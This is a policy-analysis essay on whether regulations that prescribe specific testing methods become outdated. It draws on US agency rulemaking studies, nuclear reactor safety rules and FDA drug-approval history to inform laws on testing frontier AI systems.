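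The evidence came mostly from case studies of a few notoriously slow rules. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined whether those cases were typical. They collected the rules that the Department of the Interior put out for public comment from 1950 to 1990, which came to 2,718 final rules on subjects such as hunting, grazing, mining and endangered species. They compared the years before and after ossification supposedly began.

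| Interior Department rules | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

Rulemaking did become much slower, but Yackee and Yackee judged the evidence for serious or widespread ossification to be fairly weak. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and abandoned hardly any more of its proposals. Even then, about 90% of its rules were final within two years, and only 17 rules overall took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee based their two-year yardstick on McGarity's remarks about how quickly another agency had worked in the 1960s. They also suggested that the extra time had some benefit, since early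 rules had often answered the public's comments in a single sentence.

How much an agency slows down on harder subjects matters more for AI than the overall averages. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but slightly under 60% of its rules on endangered species, which are often controversial and can depend on complex science.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had counted the wrong rules. Pierce, also a law professor, acknowledged that he was not neutral, having long accepted the ossification thesis. He argued that the thesis had always concerned only high-stakes, controversial rules, about a hundred a year, which the White House classes as economically significant. Thousands of minor rules go through quickly and dominate any average that includes them. He also objected that the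 Yackees had measured time only from a rule's proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants found that the agency spent about four years on a rule before proposing it and one and a half years afterwards. Courts reject final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow, so agencies try to have a rule nearly finished before they propose it.

Pierce then applied EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and concluded that most of its rules had really taken six to eight years. That conclusion goes too far because he started from two years, the time by which about 90% of the later rules were final, so his estimate describes the slowest rules. The typical later rule took between 200 days and a year after proposal, which the same ratio would turn into a total of two to four years. Even that range assumes that a hunting rule needs as much preparation as a rule on toxic emissions.

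Pierce is right, though, that nobody had systematically timed a large set of economically significant rules, and he concedes that this gap weakens his own argument as well as the opposing one. The OSHA figures are the closest substitute. They cover only standards that the agency considered significant, and they include the time before the proposal. They support Pierce on how long important rules take, but they show no steady trend. The average was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. A federal rule telling frontier AI developers which tests to run would almost certainly be contested, since it would apply to a few very rich companies that can afford to sue. OSHA's record is probably a better guide to how long such a rule would take than the Interior Department's.

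Scholars on both sides mostly measured how long agencies take to write rules, but whether a rule becomes outdated depends just as much on how often the agency amends it. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) traced 183 original rules from EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission and found 462 later revisions. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once. The rate was nearly 90% at EPA and just over half at the other two.

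Agencies do revise rules after issuing them, but many of the revisions were tiny. One replaced "of" with "or" in a table heading. Another, which OSHA also called a correction, replaced "should" with "shall" and apparently turned advice about concrete construction into a legal duty. Only a third of the revisions went through formal public comment. The count also cannot show whether the revisions kept up with the science, because an agency can amend a rule repeatedly and still leave an obsolete method in it.

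The closest parallel to a law on AI testing is EPA's rules telling chemical companies how to test particular substances for toxicity. EPA had revised all 21 of the rules in the sample, and only four of the 52 revisions went through formal comment. Most of the time, the agency and the manufacturers agreed on a change by letter, and EPA published it later in an annual batch. In one case, EPA approved a different exposure time for a test on mice. An agency can therefore adjust a named test without spending years doing so. But EPA generally published the new wording without explaining its meaning or the reason for the change, so outsiders could not tell whether a change improved the test or was a concession.

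Firms also influence which rules an agency reopens. Christopher Walker, reviewing the study for Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, highlights its finding that interest groups' requests and petitions prompted many revisions, while Congress and the president prompted few. AI developers would have much more reason to complain about a test that was expensive or that their models kept failing than about one that had become too easy.

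### A model of how quickly a named method goes out of date

A simple model shows how these delays combine. Suppose that drafters write the best available method into a rule, and that better methods arrive at a constant rate, so that each method stays the best for *L* months on average. The chance that the drafters' choice is still the best after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/*L*). If drafting takes *D* months and a revision replaces the rule *T* months after it takes effect, the share of the rule's life in which its method is current is the average of that chance between month *D* and month *D* + *T*:

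share current = e^(−*D*/*L*) × (*L*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*L*))

The first factor is the chance that the method is still current when drafting ends. The rest is the chance that it then stays current, averaged over the time the rule is in force.

| Average life of a method (*L*) | Drafting time (*D*) | Time between revisions (*T*) | Share of the rule's life in which the method is current |
|---|---|---|---|
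| 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | 3% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 24 months | 26% |
| 60 months | 24 months | 60 months | 42% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 1 month | 88% |

Frequent revision can't make up for slow drafting. If a method stays the best for a year on average and drafting takes two years, the required method will be the best at most 14% of the time, even if the agency issues a new version every week, because it chose each version's method two years earlier. Drafting time should be measured from when the agency commits to a method, which is often at the proposal. At OSHA's average of 39 months from proposal to final rule, a method that lasts a year on average would have a 4% chance of still being the best when the rule took effect.

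What a rule names matters as much as how quickly governments write and revise it. The first and third rows differ only in how long the method lasts, but the share rises from 3% in the first to 42% in the third. Anthropic's first fixed testing requirements lasted roughly 12 months, while general practices have lasted much longer.

These percentages are illustrations, and the assumptions behind them are crude. The model assumes a constant rate of replacement, so a method that has lasted five years is as likely to be replaced next month as one invented last week. In reality, a method that has lasted is often less likely to be replaced, so drafters who choose established methods should do better than the model predicts. The model also assumes that there is one best method at a time and that every revision adopts it. Where several methods work about equally well, a rule can name one of them for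 years with little loss. The percentages also don't measure harm, since a method that is out of date 97% of the time may be nearly as good as its successor.

### Ways to update rules faster

Leaving technical details to an agency avoids the need for a new act each time a test changes, but it saves time only if the agency's procedure is quicker than the legislature's. This is the usual advice, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends that Parliament leave most thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to authorities with the money and expertise to set them. How quickly an agency can act depends on how much proof the law requires and how closely judges check it. OSHA writes its standards under powers that Congress delegated to it, and it still takes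 seven years.

Agencies can also issue guidance, which needs no comment period and is normally not binding. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), who opposes most new legislation aimed at AI, cites McGarity in warning that agencies already avoid rulemaking in favour of guidance and informal enforcement, which reduces transparency and accountability. Yackee and Yackee describe a less worrying count, in which five agencies issued on average only about eight significant guidance documents for every hundred rules from 1996 to 2006. That count relied on the agencies' own website listings, so it would have missed pressure they applied in letters or speeches. Guidance on AI tests could change quickly, but it would not necessarily prevent lock-in. A cautious developer may stick to the test in the guidance because the regulator has said it is acceptable.

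OSHA has a poor record of updating rules based on outside standards. In its first two years, the agency could adopt industry bodies' voluntary standards without taking public comments, and hundreds of its current requirements are based on about 200 of these standards. The law did not explicitly require OSHA to keep them up to date, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of progress in equipment and machinery. A rule could instead refer to the latest edition of a standard. It would then stay current as long as the outside body kept updating the standard, but that body, whose members often include the regulated firms, could change the law.

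A sunset date makes a rule expire unless the government renews it. OSHA's emergency standards work much like this. The agency can issue one at once but must replace it with a permanent standard within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five at least in part. When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had issued none since, partly because six months was too short to assemble the evidence for a permanent standard. The federal mine safety agency, which has a similar power but regulates one industry and faces a more lenient standard of review, had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. A short sunset therefore suits an agency that can finish the replacement in time, but otherwise protection may lapse or the agency may decide not to act at all.

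Any quick procedure for revising a rule can also be used to weaken it. In *Optimal Ossification*, the legal scholar Aaron Nielson argues that delay can be valuable. AI developers have loosened their own frameworks, which gives his argument some force. One precaution would be to let a regulator add or tighten a test quickly but require public comment before it drops one. Old tests would still stay in place longer, causing some of the diversion of effort that opponents of prescriptive rules worry about.

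Deadlines and scheduled reviews speed up agencies without removing public comment. Congress or a court had set time limits for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress had also let OSHA skip some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine. For toxic air pollutants, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its technology-based standards at least every eight years and revise them where necessary. In the model, an eight-year cycle combined with the year and a half that EPA took from proposal to final rule would keep the required method current 37% of the time if methods last five years, but only 3% if they last one.

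A scheduled review also needs new evidence to consider. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed American health, safety and environmental programmes for planned adaptation, in which a programme revises its rules when relevant knowledge appears and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. It found five such programmes, in fields that included air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety, though this was an initial survey and there may be others. *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (IRGC, 2015) quotes the survey's conclusion that the approach is rare but "deserves more attention". For AI, planned adaptation would mean setting a date to review existing tests and paying for research into better ones, so that the regulator would not have to rely mostly on what developers chose to tell it.

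## Nuclear power: safety calculations written into law

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a rule for calculating whether a reactor would survive the loss of its cooling water. Nobody can break the largest pipe in a working reactor to test this, so the regulator has to rely on a model of the accident. The rule, which the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, published in January 1974, closely parallels a law that names an AI safety test. Parts of the 1974 text remain in force, although researchers developed better methods decades ago.

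### What the calculation does

Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and still around 1% a few hours later. That is enough to destroy the fuel unless emergency pumps refill the reactor in time.

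A loss-of-coolant analysis calculates whether a reactor's emergency cooling would keep the fuel from overheating if a pipe broke. An engineer assumes a break of a certain size, then computes how fast the water escapes, how much decay heat the fuel produces, when the emergency water arrives and how hot the fuel's cladding gets in the meantime. The engineer repeats this for other breaks, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, to find the worst case.

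*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations, sets limits that the worst case must stay within. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. Both limits exist because hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam and becomes brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it, leaving a heap of loose fuel pellets that is harder to cool than an intact core.

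Those limits set a result, so that half of the rule looks performance-based. The other half, Appendix K, is prescriptive because it fixed the calculation itself. According to an NRC staff paper, Appendix K describes about 40 required and acceptable features of a model, and the original rule allowed no other kind of model. For decay heat, according to the eCFR, Appendix K requires engineers to use the values in a proposed standard that an American Nuclear Society committee approved in October 1971, multiplied by 1.2. If the standard's value is 3% of full power, the calculation must use 3.6%.

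The rule also named the metal. It covered fuel in zircaloy cladding, and in 1992 the NRC added ZIRLO, an alloy made by Westinghouse.

### Too cautious about heat

A new decay-heat standard came out in 1979, with better data and an uncertainty much smaller than 20%. Reactor companies could not switch to it, because the law required the old one. NRC's *Item C-5* describes a compromise in which the staff accepted the 1979 data, but only as grounds for relaxing cautious assumptions that the rule did not require. In 1983 the staff took the same approach to statistical estimates of uncertainty. Companies could therefore use realistic assumptions in every part of the calculation except those the rule had fixed.

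The NRC removed this obstacle in 1988, citing the considerable research done since the original rule (NRC 1988). A company may now use any model that describes the accident realistically, as long as it compares the model with experiments, estimates the uncertainty and shows a "high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. Companies may still use Appendix K instead. The NRC took eight years to propose the change and another 18 months to issue the final rule.

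The delay probably did little harm to safety. The NRC judged that the decay-heat issue involved no significant change in public risk, which makes sense, because assuming too much heat makes the calculation conservative. But plant owners had to design and run their reactors around a worse accident than they expected. Of the three harms, this was diversion, with some blocking of better methods.

Smaller corrections followed. Appendix K had required engineers to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for measurement error. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let owners use a smaller margin, which they could justify with more accurate instruments.

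Yet Appendix K still cites the 1971 proposal. The staff paper that counted its features also described how to replace that standard with one from 1994. But NRC researchers had by then found that other parts of the Appendix K method were not cautious enough, and the exaggerated decay heat helped make up for them. Correcting only the decay heat could have made the whole calculation less safe. An AI regulator could face the same problem if it replaced one harsh test in a set, since that test may be making up for gaps in the others.

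### Not cautious enough about brittle metal

The oxidation limit turned out to be too lenient, which is more dangerous than being too strict. Experiments in the 2000s showed that cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal operation, and that this hydrogen helps make it brittle in an accident. Old, corroded cladding could therefore fail before oxidation reached 17%, so passing the legal test did not show that it would survive.

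The NRC tried to fix this. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed criteria that accounted for the new findings and did not depend on the brand of alloy. The staff then prepared a final version, NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, but the Commission had not adopted it by July 2026, when section 50.46 still contained the 17% limit and the two named metals. In the meantime, the NRC relied on its own assessment that operating plants had enough margin to be safe. That assessment may well be right, but for over a decade the protection came from the regulator's judgment rather than the rule.

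Naming the alloys caused a separate problem. Fuel makers developed cladding that corrodes less, such as Framatome's M5 and Westinghouse's Optimized ZIRLO. Neither legally counts as zircaloy or ZIRLO, so a plant that wanted to use one had to ask the NRC for an exemption. The NRC routinely granted these exemptions, and the new alloys spread through the industry. The rule delayed the better alloys but didn't keep them out, and only the plants that switched to them had to file the extra paperwork.

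### A 1991 standard and the move to digital controls

The NRC often writes technical requirements by citing an industry standard. For the systems that shut a reactor down and start its emergency equipment, it cites Standard 603 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). NRC's *Codes and Standards* (1999) adopted the 1991 edition, which became mandatory for new plants and voluntary for existing ones. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2009* later proposed moving to the 2009 edition, but the NRC never completed the change. The 1991 edition was still the legal reference in December 2025, when NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed replacing it.

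During those years the technology changed from analogue circuits to software. Safety systems have several redundant channels, so that if one fails the others still work. With software, the same bug may be in every channel and disable all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The 2018 edition has a clause on common-cause failure that the 1991 edition lacks.

American plants were slow to install digital safety systems, but there is only weak evidence that the old standard was the cause. An article in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) pointed out that plants could propose alternatives or ask for exemptions. Because an equivalence clause was available, meeting the standard was easier than satisfying the NRC's separate policy on software failures. The Commission has since relaxed that policy to accept arguments based on risk and on safeguards other than a different kind of backup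 system.

The old standard did make the law confusing. Plants with construction permits from before 1971 can follow the terms of their original licences, those from 1971 to 1999 can choose between older standards and the 1991 edition, and newer ones must use the 1991 edition. The opening speaker at a briefing for the NRC's independent safety advisers called the question of which version applies to which plant "somewhat complex".

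The NRC's plan for adopting the 2018 edition is a useful model for drafting rules. Only the first sentence of the new clause, which requires plants to address common-cause failures, would be binding. The NRC would treat the rest, which lists methods for doing so, as guidance, partly because its policy already accepts methods not on the list.

### What the Kemeny Commission said

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow from them, and about half the core melted. President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate.

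The Kemeny Commission made the best-known case against detailed safety rules in its 1979 report. It found that the industry and its regulator were preoccupied with regulations, and wrote that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety". It argued that rules this voluminous and complex could make plants less safe. British investigators reached a similar view of paperwork after a military aircraft caught fire in 2006.

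The report also connected this attitude to the emergency cooling analysis. Engineers had concentrated on the largest pipe breaks because they assumed that equipment able to handle those could handle anything smaller. But a small leak, like the one at Three Mile Island, develops slowly enough for operators to make mistakes, whereas a large break happens so fast that machines have to deal with it.

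This supports the premise that firms follow the rule instead of their own judgment, but does not show that the rule was out of date, because the analysis already nominally covered small breaks. The commission also blamed poor training, a confusing control room and the failure to pass on a warning from a similar incident at another plant in 1977. It based its finding about attitudes on testimony and documents, and had no lightly regulated plants for comparison.

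### When the rules changed too fast

In the 1970s, the nuclear industry complained that safety rules changed too often, which is nearly the opposite of lock-in. Regulators kept adding and revising requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign systems and sometimes tear out finished work. Builders would have spent less under a rule that stayed outdated for ten years than under one that improved every year.

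*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines five decades of American cost data. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, when experience should have made them cheaper. "Soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. At recent plants, workers' productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Regulation made reactors more expensive, but the study does not support blaming it for most of the increase, and it gives no reason to think that safety methods fixed by law were the main problem.

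The NRC responded to unstable rules with the Backfit Rule, which it strengthened in the 1980s. Before the agency can make an existing plant change its design or procedures, it has to show that the change meets specific standards of justification. The rule protects owners from constantly changing requirements, but it also helps explain why plants of different ages follow different editions of the same standard.

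Frontier AI developers have a weaker case for this kind of stability. A reactor runs for 40 years or more and is very expensive to alter, while a developer replaces its main model within months and could build a new requirement into the next one. Adapting to frequent changes in a test would still take money and staff time, but it wouldn't require physical reconstruction.

### Two ways to meet the fire rules

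In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including many that controlled safety equipment. The NRC responded in 1980 with Appendix R, which requires older plants to protect the cables they need for a safe shutdown. If two redundant sets of cables share an area, the plant can separate them with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. If it adds detectors and automatic sprinklers, it can instead use a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of space with nothing flammable in it.

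Inspectors can check these requirements with a tape measure, but the layouts of many plants were fixed before the rule existed and had no room for the required 20 feet. The NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Some plants relied on workers to run to a valve and turn it by hand, or kept people on fire watch for long periods instead of making repairs.

Since 2004 plants have had an alternative, NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. A plant that chooses it models where fires could start, which cables they would damage and how likely that is to damage the core. The plant can then spend more on the dangerous rooms and less on the others.

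| | Appendix R | NFPA 805 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Prescriptive: barriers, distances and sprinklers | Largely performance-based, using a model of fire risk |
| Status | The default for older plants | Optional since 2004 |
| Main cost | Physical changes, exemptions and fire watches | Analysis costing millions of dollars per reactor, plus any changes it calls for |
| Main weakness | Fits some plants badly | Needs scarce specialists, and depends on the model |

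By April 2008, according to a GAO report that year, the owners of 46 of the country's 104 reactors had announced they would switch. Plant officials told GAO that the analysis could cost millions of dollars per reactor and might reveal a need for expensive modifications. In 2010, six years after the option became available, Shearon Harris in North Carolina became the first plant to win approval.

No American reactor has suffered core damage from a fire under either system, so we cannot tell from the accident record which is safer. By 2008, more than half of the owners had not chosen the flexible option, even though they knew the prescriptive rule's faults. A small AI company might likewise stay with a fixed test if the alternative were a long safety case. The NRC also tied the flexible option to the 2001 edition of the standard NFPA 805.

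### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

Most American reactor rules assume that ordinary water cools the core, so companies that wanted to build reactors cooled by gas or molten salt had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology. The resulting rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Under Part 53, designers can use risk analysis to work out many of their own safety requirements. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and leaves the older licensing routes in place.

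A much broader revision was already under way. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and issue final rules by 23 November 2026. The NRC's largest reactor proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came in July 2026 and is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It proposes 17 sets of changes and estimates that they would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

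The proposal would let plants choose a new version of the emergency cooling rule that treats pipe breaks differently according to their size. Design requirements for smaller breaks would stay the same. For the largest breaks, which experts consider much less likely, engineers could use realistic assumptions and count on ordinary equipment as well as safety-grade equipment. The NRC expects some plants to use this freedom to prepare better for small breaks, which the Kemeny Commission thought the industry had neglected. It also acknowledges that other changes, such as running a reactor at higher power, could increase the overall risk, and would permit them only if the increase were acceptably small.

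The new version would also include performance-based limits on brittle cladding, 12 years after the NRC first proposed them, but plants could apparently keep following the existing rule. Making a new rule optional works well when the old one is too strict, because firms have a reason to switch, but it works badly when the old one is too lax, because the firms with the least safety margin have the most reason to stay with it.

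The July proposal would also add a general equivalence clause for prescriptive criteria. It would let plants change some calculation methods without prior NRC review if they adopted an approved programme for checking their models. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a second proposal, which followed in September and covers earthquake design, control-room staffing and how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants.

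| Date in 2026 | Measure | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| April | Part 53, the technology-neutral framework | In force |
| May | More flexible mandatory hearings | In force |
| July | Main licensing proposal, including emergency cooling | Proposed |
| September | Earthquake design, staffing, reporting and new requirements for existing plants | Proposed |
| 22 October | Use of test data from Energy and War Department reactors | Final |
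| 30 October | Faster contested hearings | Final |
| 12 November | Narrower reviews by the independent safety advisers | Direct final rule announced |

The NRC left a known fault in its cladding limit for over a decade, but it can evidently move quickly when the president orders it to. According to the agency's statement in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the test-data rule was the first major change to its reactor regulations finalised under the order. The NRC finalised it less than seven months after proposing it in April. Under the agency's February schedule, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the much larger July proposal was to become final by the November deadline.

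Critics of the rewrite fear that the NRC will remove protection along with obsolete detail. Much of the dispute concerns ALARA, the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when already below the legal limit. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reported that the NRC wants to drop this principle, which countries around the world have adopted, after 50 years. Without it, plants would have less reason to reduce doses that are already legal. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, replied in POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026) that the change would replace vague expectations with clear, graded thresholds and would not lower safety standards.

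The NRC would replace ALARA, a principles-based rule, with numbers. The rewrite therefore makes some rules more flexible and others more specific, and the agency describes both kinds of change as modernisation. As with the AI companies' own frameworks, it is hard to tell whether a particular change improves a method or weakens a promise.

Outsiders have had little time to work that out. The public got 45 days to comment on the July proposal, and the NRC issued eight proposals with comment periods in July and August. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026), the White House now reviews the agency's significant rules before publication, which it historically did not do for independent agencies. The NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent safety advisers to matters important to safety, including "truly novel or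 noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The advisory committee's chairman supports the change. But flexible rules depend on someone competent checking the firms' models, and the NRC is asking its outside experts to review less while giving firms more freedom to choose their methods.

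## Drug approval: a legal standard of evidence and the drug lag debate

The NRC wrote its calculation into the rule itself, whereas Congress set only a broad standard of evidence for new medicines in 1962. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell, gradually turned that standard into a specific method. Congress has added only one sentence to the standard's definition since 1962. Critics have argued for half a century that the FDA's method keeps good drugs from patients, and they have tried to count the drugs, the years of delay and sometimes the deaths.

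### How one phrase came to mean two trials

Before 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Doctors told Senate hearings that much of the evidence behind popular medicines was worthless. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), one of them said that the same kind of evidence, doctors' impressions, had kept the profession using leeches for hundreds of years.

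The bill passed because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never approved the drug. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, a critical study from the mid-1970s, Wardell and Lasagna remark that the new requirements would not have prevented the disaster.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, passed by the U.S. Congress, required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. They defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. This definition is close to a principles-based rule, because it does not mention randomisation or placebos, or specify a number of trials.

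The FDA then had to apply the standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. It hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels spent two years reviewing about 4,000 formulations from 237 firms. They judged about 7% ineffective and gave most of the rest mixed verdicts, such as "possibly effective". To take drugs that fell short off the market, the FDA needed to define what counted as evidence, and it issued regulations doing so in 1969. A court struck them down because the agency had not asked for comments. The FDA proposed a similar text on 17 February 1970 and made it final on 8 May.

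The 1970 regulations set five criteria for a study:

- It states its objective clearly.
- It selects suitable patients and assigns them to comparable groups in a way that minimises bias.
- It explains how the investigators observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias.
- It compares the treatment with something else, by one of four listed methods.
- It summarises how the investigators analysed the data.

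Doctors' experience could corroborate such a study but not replace it. The FDA could waive criteria that did not fit if another procedure would yield acceptable evidence, which made the waiver a kind of equivalence clause.

The manufacturers sued. They largely accepted the criteria as sound science for new drugs, but wanted them issued as guidelines rather than binding rules because they were sure "even more advanced principles" would follow. They were making the ossification argument 53 years before anyone applied it to AI. The court disagreed, finding that the criteria left investigators wide areas of choice. It also observed that a study could meet all five criteria and still be scientifically invalid.

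Congress wrote "investigations", in the plural, and FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019) explains that the agency interpreted this as generally requiring at least two, "each convincing on its own". The scientific reason for requiring two is that replication guards against a drug passing by chance or because of a flaw in one study. The strongest design is usually a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

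By the usual convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, and a 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600, chance of passing two independent trials. If a drug that works passes each trial 90% of the time, the share of useless drugs among those that pass depends on what share of the candidates work.

| Candidates that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
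|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

Requiring a second trial also raises the share of working drugs that are rejected from 10% to 19%, because a working drug passes both trials only 81% of the time. The working drugs that do pass take longer to reach patients. The calculation accounts only for chance errors, and two trials with the same design flaw can both be wrong.

Even at its strictest, the two-trial rule had exceptions. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said in BioCentury's *The one-trial, two-trial conundrum*, "You need two studies, but sometimes you don't". In 1997 Congress wrote the main exception into the statute, allowing the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

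### Counting the missing drugs

British regulators also checked new drugs for safety after thalidomide, but they mostly left doctors to judge how well a drug worked. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared drug launches in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973). His book with Louis Lasagna gives the full count, which covers 180 drugs in nine fields of medicine.

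| Drugs launched 1962–1971 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Launched here first, later in the other country | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
| On sale only here at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

The other 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year.

Some of the gaps mattered a great deal to patients. Propranolol, a heart drug, was on sale in America for five years before the FDA approved it for angina. In 1975 the agency had still not approved it for high blood pressure, though British doctors had long used it for both conditions. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs. Britain also had a much safer kind of sleeping pill about five years before the United States. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that sedatives and sleeping pills caused at least 3,700 accidental American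 deaths over a period of that length. Judging by how widely New Zealand had adopted the safer drug, they thought a third of the deaths from sleeping pills were avoidable, though they admitted that this evidence was circumstantial.

The economist Sam Peltzman compared drug introductions in the United States before and after 1962. By his 1973 count, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The average fell abruptly, from 44 a year in 1959–1962 to 17 a year in the next four years. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a collection of arguments against the agency, reports that he reached the same conclusion when he compared the later figures with a forecast.

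Peltzman then weighed consumers' gain from fewer useless drugs against their loss of useful ones. According to *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in *Reason*, he estimated the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs.

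### Objections to the drug lag studies

Drug discovery slowed in other countries too. Economists using the British industry as a control found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold there during the 1960s, compared with about sixfold in the United States. Differences specific to the United States would then explain the remaining factor of roughly two. The 1962 law is the obvious candidate, but thalidomide had also made companies and officials more cautious, and counts of drug launches can't separate the two effects.

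The studies also counted drugs without assessing how good they were. The FDA argued that Britain's extra drugs included some unusually toxic ones, such as guanoxan, a blood pressure drug that could damage the liver. Wardell and Lasagna answered with sales figures suggesting that British doctors hardly used guanoxan. They found few cases in which a British drug had caused serious harm that Americans escaped, and argued that Britain's better system for spotting side effects after launch made early approval safer.

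Later events weakened this defence, because earlier access to a drug is a gain only if the drug turns out to be worth having. Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, had been counted as a distinct medical advantage, provided that the drug prevented vascular disease. An American trial had already failed to support its use in people who had had a heart attack, and a large European trial published in 1978 found more deaths among the people taking it. Practolol, another British heart drug, damaged patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

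Peltzman's finding on ineffective drugs is the weakest part of his case. He concluded that the market already punished companies that sold useless medicines. Yet the Academy's panels found that most drugs on sale had at best mixed support for their makers' claims, after up to 28 years on the market. If doctors could not tell from experience which drugs worked, the drugs they chose are poor evidence of what the law achieved.

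I would not dismiss the lag itself, and neither did most later counts.

The gap between Britain and the United States narrowed in some fields between 1972 and 1974, when the FDA was modernising its reviews, but it did not close. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that 114 drugs reached Britain first and 41 the United States. The lag averaged 1.9 years in both halves of the last decade the update examined.

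### What changed after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application but did not change the standard of evidence. The agency used the fees to hire reviewers and accepted deadlines for its decisions.

In a 2005 working paper, Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated that faster access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe, with an extreme upper bound of about 56,000 years of life lost.

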